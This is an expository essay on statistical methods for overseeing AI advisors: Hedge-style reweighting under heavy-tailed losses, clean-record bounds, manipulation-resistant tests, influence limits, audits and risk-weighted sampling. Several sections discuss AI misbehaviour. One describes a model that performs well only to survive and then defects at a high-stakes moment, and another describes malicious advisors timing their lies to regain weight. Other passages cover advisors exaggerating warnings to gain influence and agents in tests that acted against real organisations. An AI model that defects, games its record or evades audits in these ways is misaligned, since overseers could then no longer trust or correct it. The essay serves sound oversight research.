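At $\epsilon = 1$ the average of $r^2$ is at most $4\theta$, so the average amount dropped from one advisor's record at round 1,000 is at most $4{,}000/550$, or about 7. This bound shrinks as the threshold grows. Its sum over a whole run is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average amount dropped per round goes to zero as $T$ grows.

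A higher threshold would drop less, but it would also mean a lower learning rate, so the overseer would take longer to find the best advisor. The formula for $\beta_t$ balances the amount dropped against this delay.

The guarantee is for expected regret, which averages over good and bad luck. Most runs may contain no extreme loss, while a run that does has regret far above the average. The guarantee also assumes that the overseer survives to play the next round. The constants are again large, and for the running example the explicit limit is about 160,000, far more than the overseer could lose.

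### Noise or signal?

The first reason to clip losses is that a good advisor can be unlucky. The Watchful advisor misses a fifth of all harmful actions, so a single miss is weak evidence of its skill. The size of the resulting loss depends on the action and may have nothing to do with the advisor's skill. If the loss is a million, an unclipped update at round 1,000 would multiply the advisor's relative weight by about $e^{-1800}$. To recover, the advisor would need to incur about a million less loss than its rivals.

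Huge recorded losses can also be mistakes. Moulin and colleagues mention noisy data and outliers among the reasons to study heavy tails. If $\theta$ really is 1,000, a loss of a million should occur at most once in a billion rounds, so if one is recorded, somebody probably entered the wrong severity. An attacker would also find it much harder to destroy trust in a good advisor by forging one incident report.

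The standard proof also requires each round to change the weights by only a limited factor. Shibukawa and Ito explain that without clipping, the bound for their adaptive rule would include a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the gap.

The argument against clipping is that catastrophes may be the only events that separate a good advisor from a bad one. In Shibukawa and Ito's example, one advisor is perfect, so a single error proves that the advisor who made it is not the perfect one. A rule that drops that error discards the proof, and it keeps its guarantee only because the guarantee ignores constant factors. The running example has only ten informative events, and the rule can clip the gaps from about the first three.

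Whether to clip large losses depends largely on what determines their size. Clipping removes noise if the size mostly reflects luck, such as which database an agent happened to delete. But if some advisors specifically miss the most destructive actions, clipping discards evidence about which advisors those are. A single loss doesn't give the rule enough information to distinguish these cases.

An overseer can avoid part of the problem by using the logarithmic score to set the advisors' weights and putting a floor under the probabilities they state, because that score doesn't depend on how much damage an action does.

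### When nobody knows how heavy the tail is

An overseer will rarely know $\theta$ and can learn almost nothing about the part that matters from 1,000 actions without harm. Over those actions, the Watchful advisor's average squared loss is about 0.02 and the Silent advisor's is 0, whereas the true averages are about 200 and 1,000.

Shibukawa and Ito's main rule therefore builds its thresholds from the gaps it sees. If an advisor's threshold is $s$, a gap of $x$ raises that advisor's own scale by

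$$\min\left\{\frac{x^2}{s},\ |x|\right\}$$

divided by $1 + \ln K$. Small gaps count by their square and large ones only by their size. The rule also keeps a shared scale, which grows by the weighted average of these increases, and uses whichever is larger as the advisor's threshold. The increase is never more than $|x|^{1+\epsilon}/s^{\epsilon}$, whatever $\epsilon$ is, so a single rule can achieve the best growth rate for every $\epsilon$ without knowing which one applies.

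The drawback appears at the first catastrophe after a quiet start. After 1,000 actions with no loss above 1, none of the thresholds can exceed 28. If an advisor with 10% of the weight then misses a harmful action alone, its gap of $-900$ raises its threshold to about 300 at most, so the rule drops the gap. The other advisors' gaps of $+100$ raise their thresholds to about 83 at most, so the rule drops those too, and the running totals don't change. The higher thresholds pull the weights back towards equality. This helps any advisor that lost weight through early false alarms, but it also helps the advisor that just missed the harmful action.

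A dropped loss can also slow later learning. Shibukawa and Ito show this for the earlier rules of Moulin and colleagues, using a run in which a single spike gives one advisor a loss of $B$ and another a gain of $B$. With ten equally weighted advisors and $B = 1{,}000$, the rules drop both gaps and leave the weights unchanged, but the squared gaps still enter the totals that set the learning rates. Each of the eight advisors that the spike didn't affect now has a scale of about 447, which in one of the two rules means a learning rate of about 0.0034. At that rate, one of these eight would have to raise about 200 more false alarms than another before its relative weight halved.

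When $\epsilon$ is below 1, this multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as a power of the number of advisors, $K$. At $\epsilon = 1/2$ the factor is $K^{1/6}$, or about 3.2 for a thousand advisors. Shibukawa and Ito's rule removes this factor because large gaps raise its thresholds less.

Their rule is still vulnerable to rare spikes, though. They construct a case with two advisors in which one is better by 1/64 per round on average, and a rare spike in round $\tau$ has size $\tau$. If the first spike comes at round 1,000 and no other follows, the worse advisor keeps more than a quarter of the weight for the next 1,000 rounds. Regret in this case keeps growing with the length of the run. When one advisor is consistently better and the overseer knows $\epsilon$ and $\theta$, the simpler rule keeps regret below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

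A second adaptive rule, which updates the latest weights instead of recalculating them from running totals, comes close, with regret in such cases that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Shibukawa and Ito leave open whether any rule can avoid the logarithm without the advance knowledge.

### When the overseer sees only the chosen advisor's loss

All of these results assume full feedback. The bandit case is harder. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, proved that without further assumptions, a rule that has to work without $\epsilon$ or without $\theta$ can't match the guarantees of rules that are given both.

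An advisor with mediocre results so far may, on rare occasions, produce a very large gain. An overseer that sees only the results of the advisor it follows has to keep trying such an advisor to find out, and how often depends on how large the gain could be. With full feedback, the overseer would see the gain whichever advisor it followed.

Genalti and Metelli (2026) show in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that, at $\epsilon = 1$, the best worst-case regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ when $\theta$ is unknown, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when it is known. Ignoring constants, this raises regret from 100 to 464 after 10,000 rounds, and from 1,000 to 10,000 after a million. Their algorithm first tries every option equally often. It then splits each option's results into groups, takes the median of the group averages so that one extreme result can't dominate, and commits to the option that looks best.

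This result is less discouraging for oversight than it sounds, because it concerns hidden benefits rather than the hidden costs of a careless advisor. Losses that are never negative satisfy the extra assumption under which Genalti and colleagues' algorithm performs nearly as well as the rules that are given $\epsilon$ and $\theta$. An advisor with a hidden cost looks good, so the overseer follows it and eventually discovers the cost.

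The discovery can still take most of the run. The algorithm has to try each option until it has seen enough nonzero results, which takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log T$ divided by the probability of such a result. For the Silent advisor, that is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.001$, or about 9,200 of the 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

The problem returns in full if missed harm goes unnoticed and each advisor instead earns 1,000 for catching a harmful action and loses 1 for a false alarm. The Silent advisor always scores 0. The Watchful advisor loses 1 on about 2% of actions and earns 1,000 on 0.08% of them, so it looks strictly worse than the Silent advisor until its first catch. These algorithms fail when an advisor's benefit is hidden in this way.

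Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, give a condition that measures how well hidden such a benefit is. Take any rare set of results with total probability $p$, and let $b$ be the part of the option's average that disappears when those results don't occur. Let $v$ be the variance of the remaining results, multiplied by their total probability. The condition is

$$b \le a\sqrt{p\,v}$$

for some constant $a$. When it holds for the best option, the ordinary results vary enough to hint at how much the overseer may not have seen yet. For the Watchful advisor under this scoring, $b$ is about 0.8 and $\sqrt{pv}$ is about 0.004, so $a$ has to be about 200. Do and Nguyen prove that the constant governing how much a rule must explore grows in proportion to $1 + a$, and their algorithm needs a value for $a$ in advance.

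With full feedback, this change in record-keeping would not affect Hedge. The change subtracts the same amount from every advisor's loss in a given round, and the rescaling step cancels any amount common to all advisors.

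## What does a long clean record prove?

The rules so far apply after an error. For most of a run, though, the overseer sees no costly errors, only a growing number of actions on which nothing went wrong.

Suppose an advisor makes a costly error on each action with probability $p$, independently of the other actions. Its chance of a clean record after $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that still fits a clean record tolerably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

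$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An advisor with an error rate above $3/n$ would have less than a 5% chance of completing $n$ actions without an error, so a clean record of $n$ actions puts a 95% upper limit of $3/n$ on the rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean actions, and a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million.

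The Silent advisor errs on 1 action in 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of a clean record after 3,000 actions. But if nine advisors err independently at this rate, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them still has a clean record after 3,000 actions each. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 5,200 actions each.

The rule limits only how often errors happen. If each error loses $B$, a clean record of $n$ actions is compatible with an average loss of up to $3B/n$ per action. With $B = 1{,}000$ and 3,000 clean actions, the limit is 1 per action, which equals the Silent advisor's average loss.

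The overseer also has to leave harmless actions out of the count, because they provide no evidence about how often an advisor misses harm. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, an advisor has to catch about 300 of them in a row. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to review about 300,000 actions to encounter that many, though planted tests are faster. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real dangerous actions in its test, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been about 6%.

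### What a prior adds

The overseer needs a prior to say how probable it is that the true error rate is below $3/n$, because the 95% limit alone doesn't give that probability. If the overseer starts by treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the limit stays at almost exactly $3/n$, and the expected error rate is $1/(n+2)$. If it has earlier evidence equivalent to $m$ clean actions, the limit falls to about $3/(n+m)$.

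A more realistic prior might allow for two kinds of advisor, a sound one that never makes a costly error and a flawed one that averages one per 1,000 actions. Each clean action multiplies the odds of a flawed advisor by 0.999.

| Chance beforehand that the advisor is flawed | After 1,000 clean actions | After 3,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 27% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 77% | 31% |

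The same record is reassuring in the first row but worrying in the last. If the flaw shows up only once in a million actions, 3,000 clean ones lower the overseer's suspicion only from 50% to 49.9%.

### When conditions change

All of these figures assume that future actions resemble past ones. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 actions in a clean record, or 1%, involved payments. The upper limit on the error rate for payments is then about 10%. If the company gives its agent a new job in which half the actions involve payments, the overall error rate could be as high as about 5%, compared with a limit of 0.1% for the old mix of actions.

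Updating the advisor causes a similar problem. Strictly speaking, a new version is a new advisor, so $n$ goes back to zero. An overseer may have good reasons to carry over some of the old record, but then it is relying on those reasons as well as on the count.

### Imitating skill with rare losses

An advisor can also get a clean record by concentrating its errors in rare, large losses. Fund managers can do this deliberately. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an invented manager, Oz, who has no skill and manages $100 million for investors.

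1. Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as a very large rise in the stock market. He sells contracts that each pay $1 million if it happens, at their fair price of $100,000.
2. He puts the investors' money and the proceeds into Treasury bills that yield 4%. This covers 111 contracts, because their sale brings in another $11 million.
3. With a 90% chance the event doesn't happen, and the fund has grown to about $115.5 million. Otherwise Oz pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with $4.5 million.

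Before fees, the investors average roughly what Treasury bills pay, but in a good year the fund appears to beat Treasury bills by more than 11 percentage points. Oz takes 2% of the fund each year and 20% of the gains above the benchmark, so he expects to earn over $19 million in five years. The fund has a 59% chance of getting through all five years without a crash, in which case nobody finds out that its expected return was only about that of Treasury bills.

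The construction works for any record. To multiply the benchmark's return by $x$ in some period, an unskilled manager sells contracts that wipe out the fund with probability $1 - 1/x$. The fund survives with probability $1/x$, so on average the manager adds nothing. Over many periods, the chance of producing the whole record is 1 divided by the product of all the $x$'s. An unskilled manager using this method has a 74% chance of beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years. If 1 manager in 10 can achieve this through skill and the other nine imitate, only about 13% of managers with a perfect ten-year record are skilled.

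More frequent reports don't help. A fund that reports daily has 3,650 clean entries after ten years, and the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.08% on the daily chance of a crash. But Oz needs a daily chance of only 0.008% to fake 3% a year.

The Silent advisor makes the same trade with warnings. It raises about 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 actions than the Watchful advisor, but each action carries a 1 in 1,250 chance of an extra loss of 1,000.

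Penalties for losses seem like the obvious cure. Suppose a manager has to deposit $\delta$, which is forfeited after a crash, and earns a fee $\phi$ for multiplying the benchmark's return by $X$. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit and gained $\delta(X-1)$, so the job has to pay more than that. An imitator gets the fee with probability $1/X$ and otherwise loses the deposit, so imitation pays if

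$$\frac{\phi}{X} > \delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives $\phi > \delta(X-1)$, which is the skilled manager's condition. Any penalty that keeps out the imitators therefore keeps out the skilled managers too. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from imitators based on returns alone, and that delayed bonuses and clawbacks also fail unless investors can see the managers' positions and strategies.

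The argument about penalties applies only partly to AI advisors. It depends on the skilled manager having a better use for the deposit, and an AI advisor has no such alternative. An overseer can therefore threaten to remove all of an advisor's weight after one miss without driving away the good advisors, but it can carry out the threat only after the miss has happened.

A good enough record of returns can eventually rule out imitation. An unskilled fund grows on average no faster than the benchmark, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ending up worth 20 times as much as the benchmark. A fund that reached that level would pass a test of skill at the 5% level, whatever options its manager had traded. But a fund that beats the benchmark by 3% a year needs about a century to get there, and even one that beats it by 20% a year needs 16 years. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* proposes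 a test that also corrects for losses that haven't happened yet, and reports that at strict significance levels the correction reduces statistical power only slightly.

### Can an ignorant advisor pass any test?

An overseer could check whether an advisor's stated probabilities are calibrated, rather than counting its errors. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a weather forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test on any sequence of days by choosing forecasts partly at random. They return to the subject in *Calibration* (2011), and Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to many other tests. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* summarises the general finding that if an honest expert who knows the true process can pass a test, an ignorant one who forecasts strategically can too.

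The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature has to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster can state them and pass, because a fair test accepts the truth with, say, 95% probability. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the order of moves doesn't matter if both sides may randomise. So a forecaster who knows nothing can randomise forecasts in a way that passes with 95% probability against every possible sequence.

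These theorems are less of a problem for oversight than they seem, because they cover only tests that must accept an honest expert in every possible world, including one where harm has no pattern. Such a test can't require useful warnings, since nobody could give any in that world. In the running example, an advisor that states 0.1% for every action is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help overseers tell which actions are more dangerous.

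An overseer that is willing to make assumptions about the world can get more from a test. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester with a suitable prior can usually tell informed experts from uninformed ones by comparing likelihoods. The test rejects informed experts in cases where the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities alone, but this seems a minor drawback because the overseer hardly needs the expert in those cases.

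Comparing two experts can also show which one is informed, even without a prior. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) explains why the impossibility result doesn't hold in this case. When only one expert is tested, a world drawn at random looks the same as the average of all the worlds that might have been drawn, so an ignorant expert can pass by forecasting from that average. If a second expert knows which world was drawn, comparing their forecasts reveals the difference.

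Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test needs only a fixed, finite number of rounds. It compares experts by how much probability each gave to what actually happened, much as Hedge does with the logarithmic score. If one advisor's probabilities are true, there is at most a 5% chance that a given rival will ever have given 20 times as much probability to the outcomes so far.

The comparison can't separate experts whose forecasts are nearly the same, and a good and a bad advisor can make nearly the same forecasts until the first harmful action. It also works only if at least one of the two is informed, because otherwise the better score just identifies the less ignorant one.

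Even a perfect test would show only that an advisor knows the probabilities. An advisor that knows them but plans to misstate them once, later on, would still get a full score.

### Errors that arrive at the worst time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this possibility in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. Learning theory can guarantee that a system won't make too many mistakes in total, but it gives little information about when they will happen. Some features of the real world never appear in training, so the overseer can never assume that the mistakes are over. Christiano therefore wants safety schemes to survive a small number of errors even if an adversary picks the timing.

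Selection is one reason to take the worst case seriously. Training keeps the models that perform well. A model can perform well because it is good at the task, or because it has something like a survival instinct and has worked out that it needs to perform well to survive. The two behave identically as long as survival depends on performance. When that pressure disappears, or the model finds another way to survive, the first will keep doing the task but the second may suddenly stop. Christiano calls this part of the essay "very weird" and isn't sure anything like it could happen.

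Reweighting limits the number of defections, because each one lowers the advisor's weight relative to any honest advisor in the pool. But it doesn't limit the loss from each defection. In the earlier case of ten advisors, one of them perfect, where the overseer drops each of the others at its first error, nine defections at different times cause a total loss of about $1.93B$. A defector that can tell how much is at stake will wait for a large $B$, and the overseer can't detect this from the advisor's earlier record.

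The limit on the number of mistakes is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts only the mistakes the overseer discovers. Christiano points out that if the overseer learns the truth about a random 1% of decisions, an average of 99 bad decisions go unnoticed before one is caught. A limit of ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

Random checks can do even worse when one small error makes a large answer wrong. Christiano imagines asking an AI whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, sees whether the answers fit together, then picks one half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a single number. If the AI is wrong about one number, its final answer is always wrong, but each check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching that number.

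A saboteur can defect repeatedly. In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) model an overseer who uses a fixed learning rate to weight an honest advisor and a malicious one that knows every outcome in advance. The malicious advisor lies when its weight is high, then tells the truth until it has regained the weight it lost. If the honest advisor is right 90% of the time and each error halves an advisor's relative weight, this strategy raises the overseer's long-run loss from 10% to at least 11.5% (it can't exceed 19%). An adaptive version of the algorithm removes the extra loss in the long run.

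### Influence that an advisor has to earn

One remedy is to cap the harm an advisor can do at the good it has already done. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* proposes such a rule for websites that recommend books or films, where a seller may create fake users to praise a product. Their *influence limiter* records how much each user's ratings have improved or worsened the predictions for other people. It then scales down the user's next rating so that the rating can do no more harm than the user's net contribution so far plus a small starting allowance. If each allowance is $c/n$, an attacker with $n$ fake accounts can do total damage of at most $c$.

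An overseer could copy the idea by blocking every action unless an advisor persuades it otherwise. The overseer would give each of the ten advisors an allowance of 10. A wrong "safe" can cause a loss of 1,000, so a new advisor's "safe" would let the action through only 1% of the time. If the action was harmless, this saves 0.01 on average, which the overseer adds to the advisor's allowance. An advisor that never errs increases its allowance by 0.1% with each harmless action and needs about 4,600 such actions to reach full influence.

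This works well against the Silent advisor. Its first harmful action takes away all the credit it has earned, and the advisor can never leave the overseer more than 10 worse off than blocking everything would. The method also caps the damage from a defector that waits for higher stakes. An advisor with 1,000 in credit has full influence over an action that could do 1,000 in damage, but only 0.1% influence over one that could do a million. The method works only if the overseer knows the possible damage in advance, which is again the problem of the unknown $B$.

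Honest advisors bear the burden. While the perfect advisor builds credit, the overseer blocks the equivalent of about 3,600 harmless actions. The Watchful advisor fares worse because it misses 1 harmful action in 5 and has roughly a 60% chance of a miss before it reaches full influence. A miss would erase its credit, as it does the Silent advisor's.

Resnick and Sami prove that some of this loss of information is unavoidable. Any rule that limits the damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest user that grows with $\log(n/c)$. It takes many ratings to distinguish an informed user from a random guesser, and until then the rule has to treat them alike. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, the only safe rule is to ignore every user. Resnick and Sami's limiter also doesn't account for attacks in which a rating does little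 immediate damage but distorts later predictions.

### Rules that make honesty the best policy

Another remedy is to remove the reward for misreporting. Proper scores do this for an advisor that maximizes its score, but an advisor may instead maximize its share of the weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual updating rules encourage such an advisor to exaggerate, even with a proper score.

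In their example, one advisor believes that an event has a 50% chance while all the others state 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so a good score helps the first advisor more than it would if the event didn't happen. The first advisor therefore does best by stating more than 50%. With ten advisors, the Brier score and a learning rate of one half, it does best by stating about 62%. An advisor in the Watchful advisor's position, with an honest estimate of 3.85% while the rest state 0, does best by stating about 7%, so wanting influence can also lead an advisor to exaggerate its warnings.

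The distortion comes from the rescaling step, in which an advisor's new share depends on everyone's losses at once. Freeman and colleagues replace it with

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left[1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})\right]$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is again the weighted average loss. This is the formula that approximated Hedge in the story of the queen's court, now used as the rule itself. The new weights sum to 1 without any rescaling. An advisor's new weight falls in a straight line as its own loss rises, so it maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss, and under a proper score that means telling the truth. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that other rules with such linear updates are honest for the same reason.

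The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for losses between 0 and 1. For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 303, compared with 107 for Hedge at its best fixed rate. Freeman and colleagues also tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from a public contest, where it did about as well as an ordinary multiplicative rule and worse than Hedge. Every rule received the same forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have been more honest under the new rule.

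The guarantee of honesty covers only an advisor that wants as much weight as possible in the next round. One that plans further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting now, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a rule that works for advisors that plan ahead too. Before each decision, the overseer picks one advisor at random for each past round and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises with its loss in that round. The overseer then follows the advisor with the fewest points. Regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{TK}$ instead of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, the same gap as between bandit and full feedback.

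Komiyama and colleagues assume that each advisor regards the rounds as independent, so nothing it sees in one round changes what it expects in later ones. They also assume that an advisor values being chosen. But a defector of the kind Christiano describes values being chosen only for what it can do with one particular decision. Under these rules it has every reason to be honest until that decision arrives, at which point the weight it would lose afterwards no longer matters to it.

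## How can an overseer learn about errors it rarely sees?

Hedge lowers each advisor's weight according to its errors, so the overseer first has to find out about them. When the overseer blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, and when it allows one, the harm may go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, had a near miss in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered this when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

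Blocked actions distort the record more systematically, because a correct warning destroys the evidence that it was correct. Suppose the overseer follows the Watchful advisor for all 10,000 actions. It blocks about 208 of them, including 8 harmful ones, and allows the other 2 harmful ones. No harm follows from the blocked actions, so a careless overseer records all 208 as false alarms:

| | Misses on record | False alarms on record | Recorded loss | True loss |
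|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful advisor | 2 | 208 | 2,208 | 2,200 |
| Silent advisor | 2 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The Silent advisor comes out ahead. Leaving the blocked actions out of the record only produces a tie, because both advisors called every allowed action safe.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies learners that get feedback only when they accept something. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) explains the name with a learner that must taste or discard each apple in a sequence. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good. Spam filters have the same problem, because users often don't check rejected emails.

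The obvious remedy is to taste a few of the apples that look bad. Take a learner designed for full feedback that would taste at most $M_+$ rotten apples and discard at most $M_-$ good ones. Whenever it wants to discard an apple, taste the apple anyway with probability $r$. Over $T$ apples, these extra tastes add at most $rT$ mistakes. The learner now needs an average of $1/r$ wrong discards before a taste reveals one, so it makes about $M_-/r$ of them. The best choice is $r = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, which limits the expected number of mistakes to

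$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

Raman and colleagues attribute this bound to the original work. If one of ten advisors is perfect, the majority rule makes at most 3 mistakes under full feedback, but the bound rises to 349 over 10,000 rounds of apple tasting. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that the tasting doesn't have to be random. The number of mistakes its rule makes grows like $\sqrt{T(k + \log K)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ is the number of advisors and $k$ is the number of mistakes the best advisor makes.

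If a small pool includes a perfect advisor, the overseer can use a much simpler rule and accept an action whenever any advisor with a clean record calls it safe. Each mistake exposes at least one flawed advisor, so a pool of ten leads to at most nine mistakes. But each mistake is a harmful action that the overseer allowed, and nine of them could cause a total loss of 9,000.

Apple tasting counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it fits this problem poorly. An action that the Watchful advisor flags has a 3.85% chance of being harmful. Allowing it in order to learn whether it is harmful causes an average loss of 38.5, whereas blocking it needlessly causes a loss of 1. The overseer should get its feedback more safely, such as by running the action in an isolated copy of the system or asking an expert to examine it.

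### Random audits

Call such an investigation an *audit*, and assume that it always establishes whether the action was harmful. Audits are expensive, so the overseer picks each action for audit with probability $r$. It then estimates each advisor's loss as

$$\hat{\ell}_i = \begin{cases} \ell_i / r & \text{if it audits the action} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $r$ is called *importance weighting*. Each audited action also counts for similar actions the overseer skipped, so the estimate is right on average and Hedge can use it in place of the real loss.

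But results can vary widely around that average. If the overseer audits 1% of actions, it finds one harmful action per 100,000 rounds. Over the 10,000 rounds of the running example, it has a 90% chance of finding none. When it does find one, each advisor that missed it receives a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000. Hedge's worst-case bound rises from 107,000 to 10.7 million.

Rules designed for heavy tails are less affected, but the main term of their bounds still grows tenfold, from about 4,800 to 48,000, because the average squared loss grows a hundredfold. Clipping also becomes a bigger problem, since the simplest of Shibukawa and Ito's rules would clip a loss of 100,000 until about round 330,000.

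The overseer can do much better by auditing actions on which the advisors disagree than by auditing at random. Hedge's relative weights depend only on the differences between advisors' losses, so an action on which all the advisors agree can't change them. The Silent and Watchful advisors disagree on about 208 actions. Auditing just those reveals that the Silent advisor lost 8,000 on them and the Watchful advisor lost 200, which accounts for the entire difference between their total losses. The same number of random audits would find 0.2 harmful actions on average.

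A few noisy advisors can undo this saving. If the other eight each flag 10% of actions at random, the pool disagrees on about 58% of actions. The overseer then has to sample which disagreements to audit and apply importance weights again. Auditing disagreements also misses harmful actions that every advisor passes, and those may matter most. An auditor with a backlog can also choose the order of its cases, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can do the same.

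After some of its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic ran a targeted audit to look for other cases, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by this search. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

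Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at random would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the four incidents. But if a filter chooses what to audit, a transcript it doesn't flag has no chance of being audited, and importance weights can't correct for that. The first scan missed an incident this way. Auditing a small random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give some idea of what the filter misses.

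### Sampling from a guess

An overseer that has some idea where catastrophes are likely can check those cases first. Ryan Carey's *Online Learning 2* develops Jessica Taylor's suggestion for doing this without distorting the scores. The learner starts with an exploration phase, in which catastrophes are acceptable because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only review the decisions. It must then pick one advisor to use for real.

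Following an advisor on an action earns a reward between 0 and 1, minus a penalty of $C/\tau$. Here $C$ is the risk of catastrophe on that action and $\tau$ is the *risk tolerance*. A $\tau$ of 1/1,000 makes a catastrophe as bad as losing 1,000 units of reward. If the chosen advisor may be worse than the best one by at most $g$, a standard bandit method needs a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{K\,(1 + 1/\tau)^2}{g^2}$$

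This is hopeless when $\tau$ is tiny. Carey's follow-up considers values around $10^{-20}$.

Taylor's idea is to draw some of the samples from a guess at the *risk distribution*, meaning the distribution of an advisor's catastrophic cases. Let $p(x)$ be how often action $x$ occurs in real use, $q(x)$ its true share of the advisor's catastrophic risk, and $\hat{q}(x)$ the guess at that share. The penalty for a sampled action becomes

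$$\min\left\{(1+g)\,a,\;\; \frac{p(x)}{\hat{q}(x)}\cdot\frac{C(x)}{\tau}\right\}$$

The ratio $p/\hat{q}$ is an importance weight, which corrects for looking at dangerous actions more often than they occur. The guess $\hat{q}$ must contain a *grain of truth*, which means that $\hat{q}(x) \ge q(x)/a$ for every action $x$, where $a$ measures how good the guess is. With $a = 10$, the overseer must give every kind of catastrophe at least a tenth of its proper share of attention.

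Unlike the earlier clipping, which discarded useful evidence, this cap does no harm. The grain of truth ensures that no sampled penalty exceeds $a$ times the advisor's average penalty. If that average is at most $1+g$, the cap never applies and the score is accurate. If the average is higher, the capped penalties still average at least $1+g$. Rewards never exceed 1, so such an advisor scores at most $-g$. Under the model's assumptions, one advisor carries no risk. That advisor scores at least 0, so the overseer won't choose the dangerous one.

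The required number of samples is now proportional to $(1+(1+g)a)^2$ instead of $(1+1/\tau)^2$. With $g = 0.1$, these factors are:

| Cost of a catastrophe, $1/\tau$ | No guess | Guess with $a = 10$ | Guess with $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 144 | 12,300 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 144 | 12,300 |

So the amount of work depends on how good the guess is and no longer on how bad a catastrophe would be. A poor guess can still waste the effort. With $a = 1,000$, the factor is 1.2 million, slightly worse than having no guess when a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000.

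A risk-free advisor is easy to find if the overseer can accept one that blocks everything. Carey notes in his follow-up that many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but a self-driving car can't. The grain of truth is a much harder requirement to meet. If the overseer looks for deleted databases and leaked passwords but never thinks of fraudulent payments, $\hat{q}$ is zero for those payments, $a$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Carey acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every advisor and every example may be very hard to find. He adds that the method fails if an AI system can escape from the simulation, because its mistakes there could then do real harm.

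A commenter asked whether all this was necessary. If each action is either catastrophic or harmless under a given advisor, any advisor with a flaw fails on at least 1 in $a$ samples from the guess. By the rule of three, $3a$ clean samples are then enough to rule out a flaw with 95% confidence, or 30 samples when $a = 10$. The reply conceded that the dependence on $a^2$ was almost certainly unnecessary. But this simple test rejects every advisor with any flaw, including the Watchful one, whereas Taylor's method can accept a little risk in exchange for more reward. The simple test seems preferable when it is realistic to expect a perfect advisor, which is not the case in most pools.

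The follow-up removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in every round. The learner picks an advisor, then either explores, which shows it the result but earns nothing, or deploys, which earns the reward but shows it nothing. It explores more often when the advisor's choice may be more dangerous. To do this, it needs danger estimates that are never too low and that add up to at most a constant multiple of the true total.

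Under these conditions, regret and the number of exploration steps both grow like $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. Average regret per round shrinks, but slowly. The learner explores in at least a fraction $T^{-1/6}$ of rounds: 22% for 10,000 rounds, 10% for a million and 1% for a trillion. Carey expected that a better method could come close to $T^{2/3}$, and presented the result as a proof of concept.

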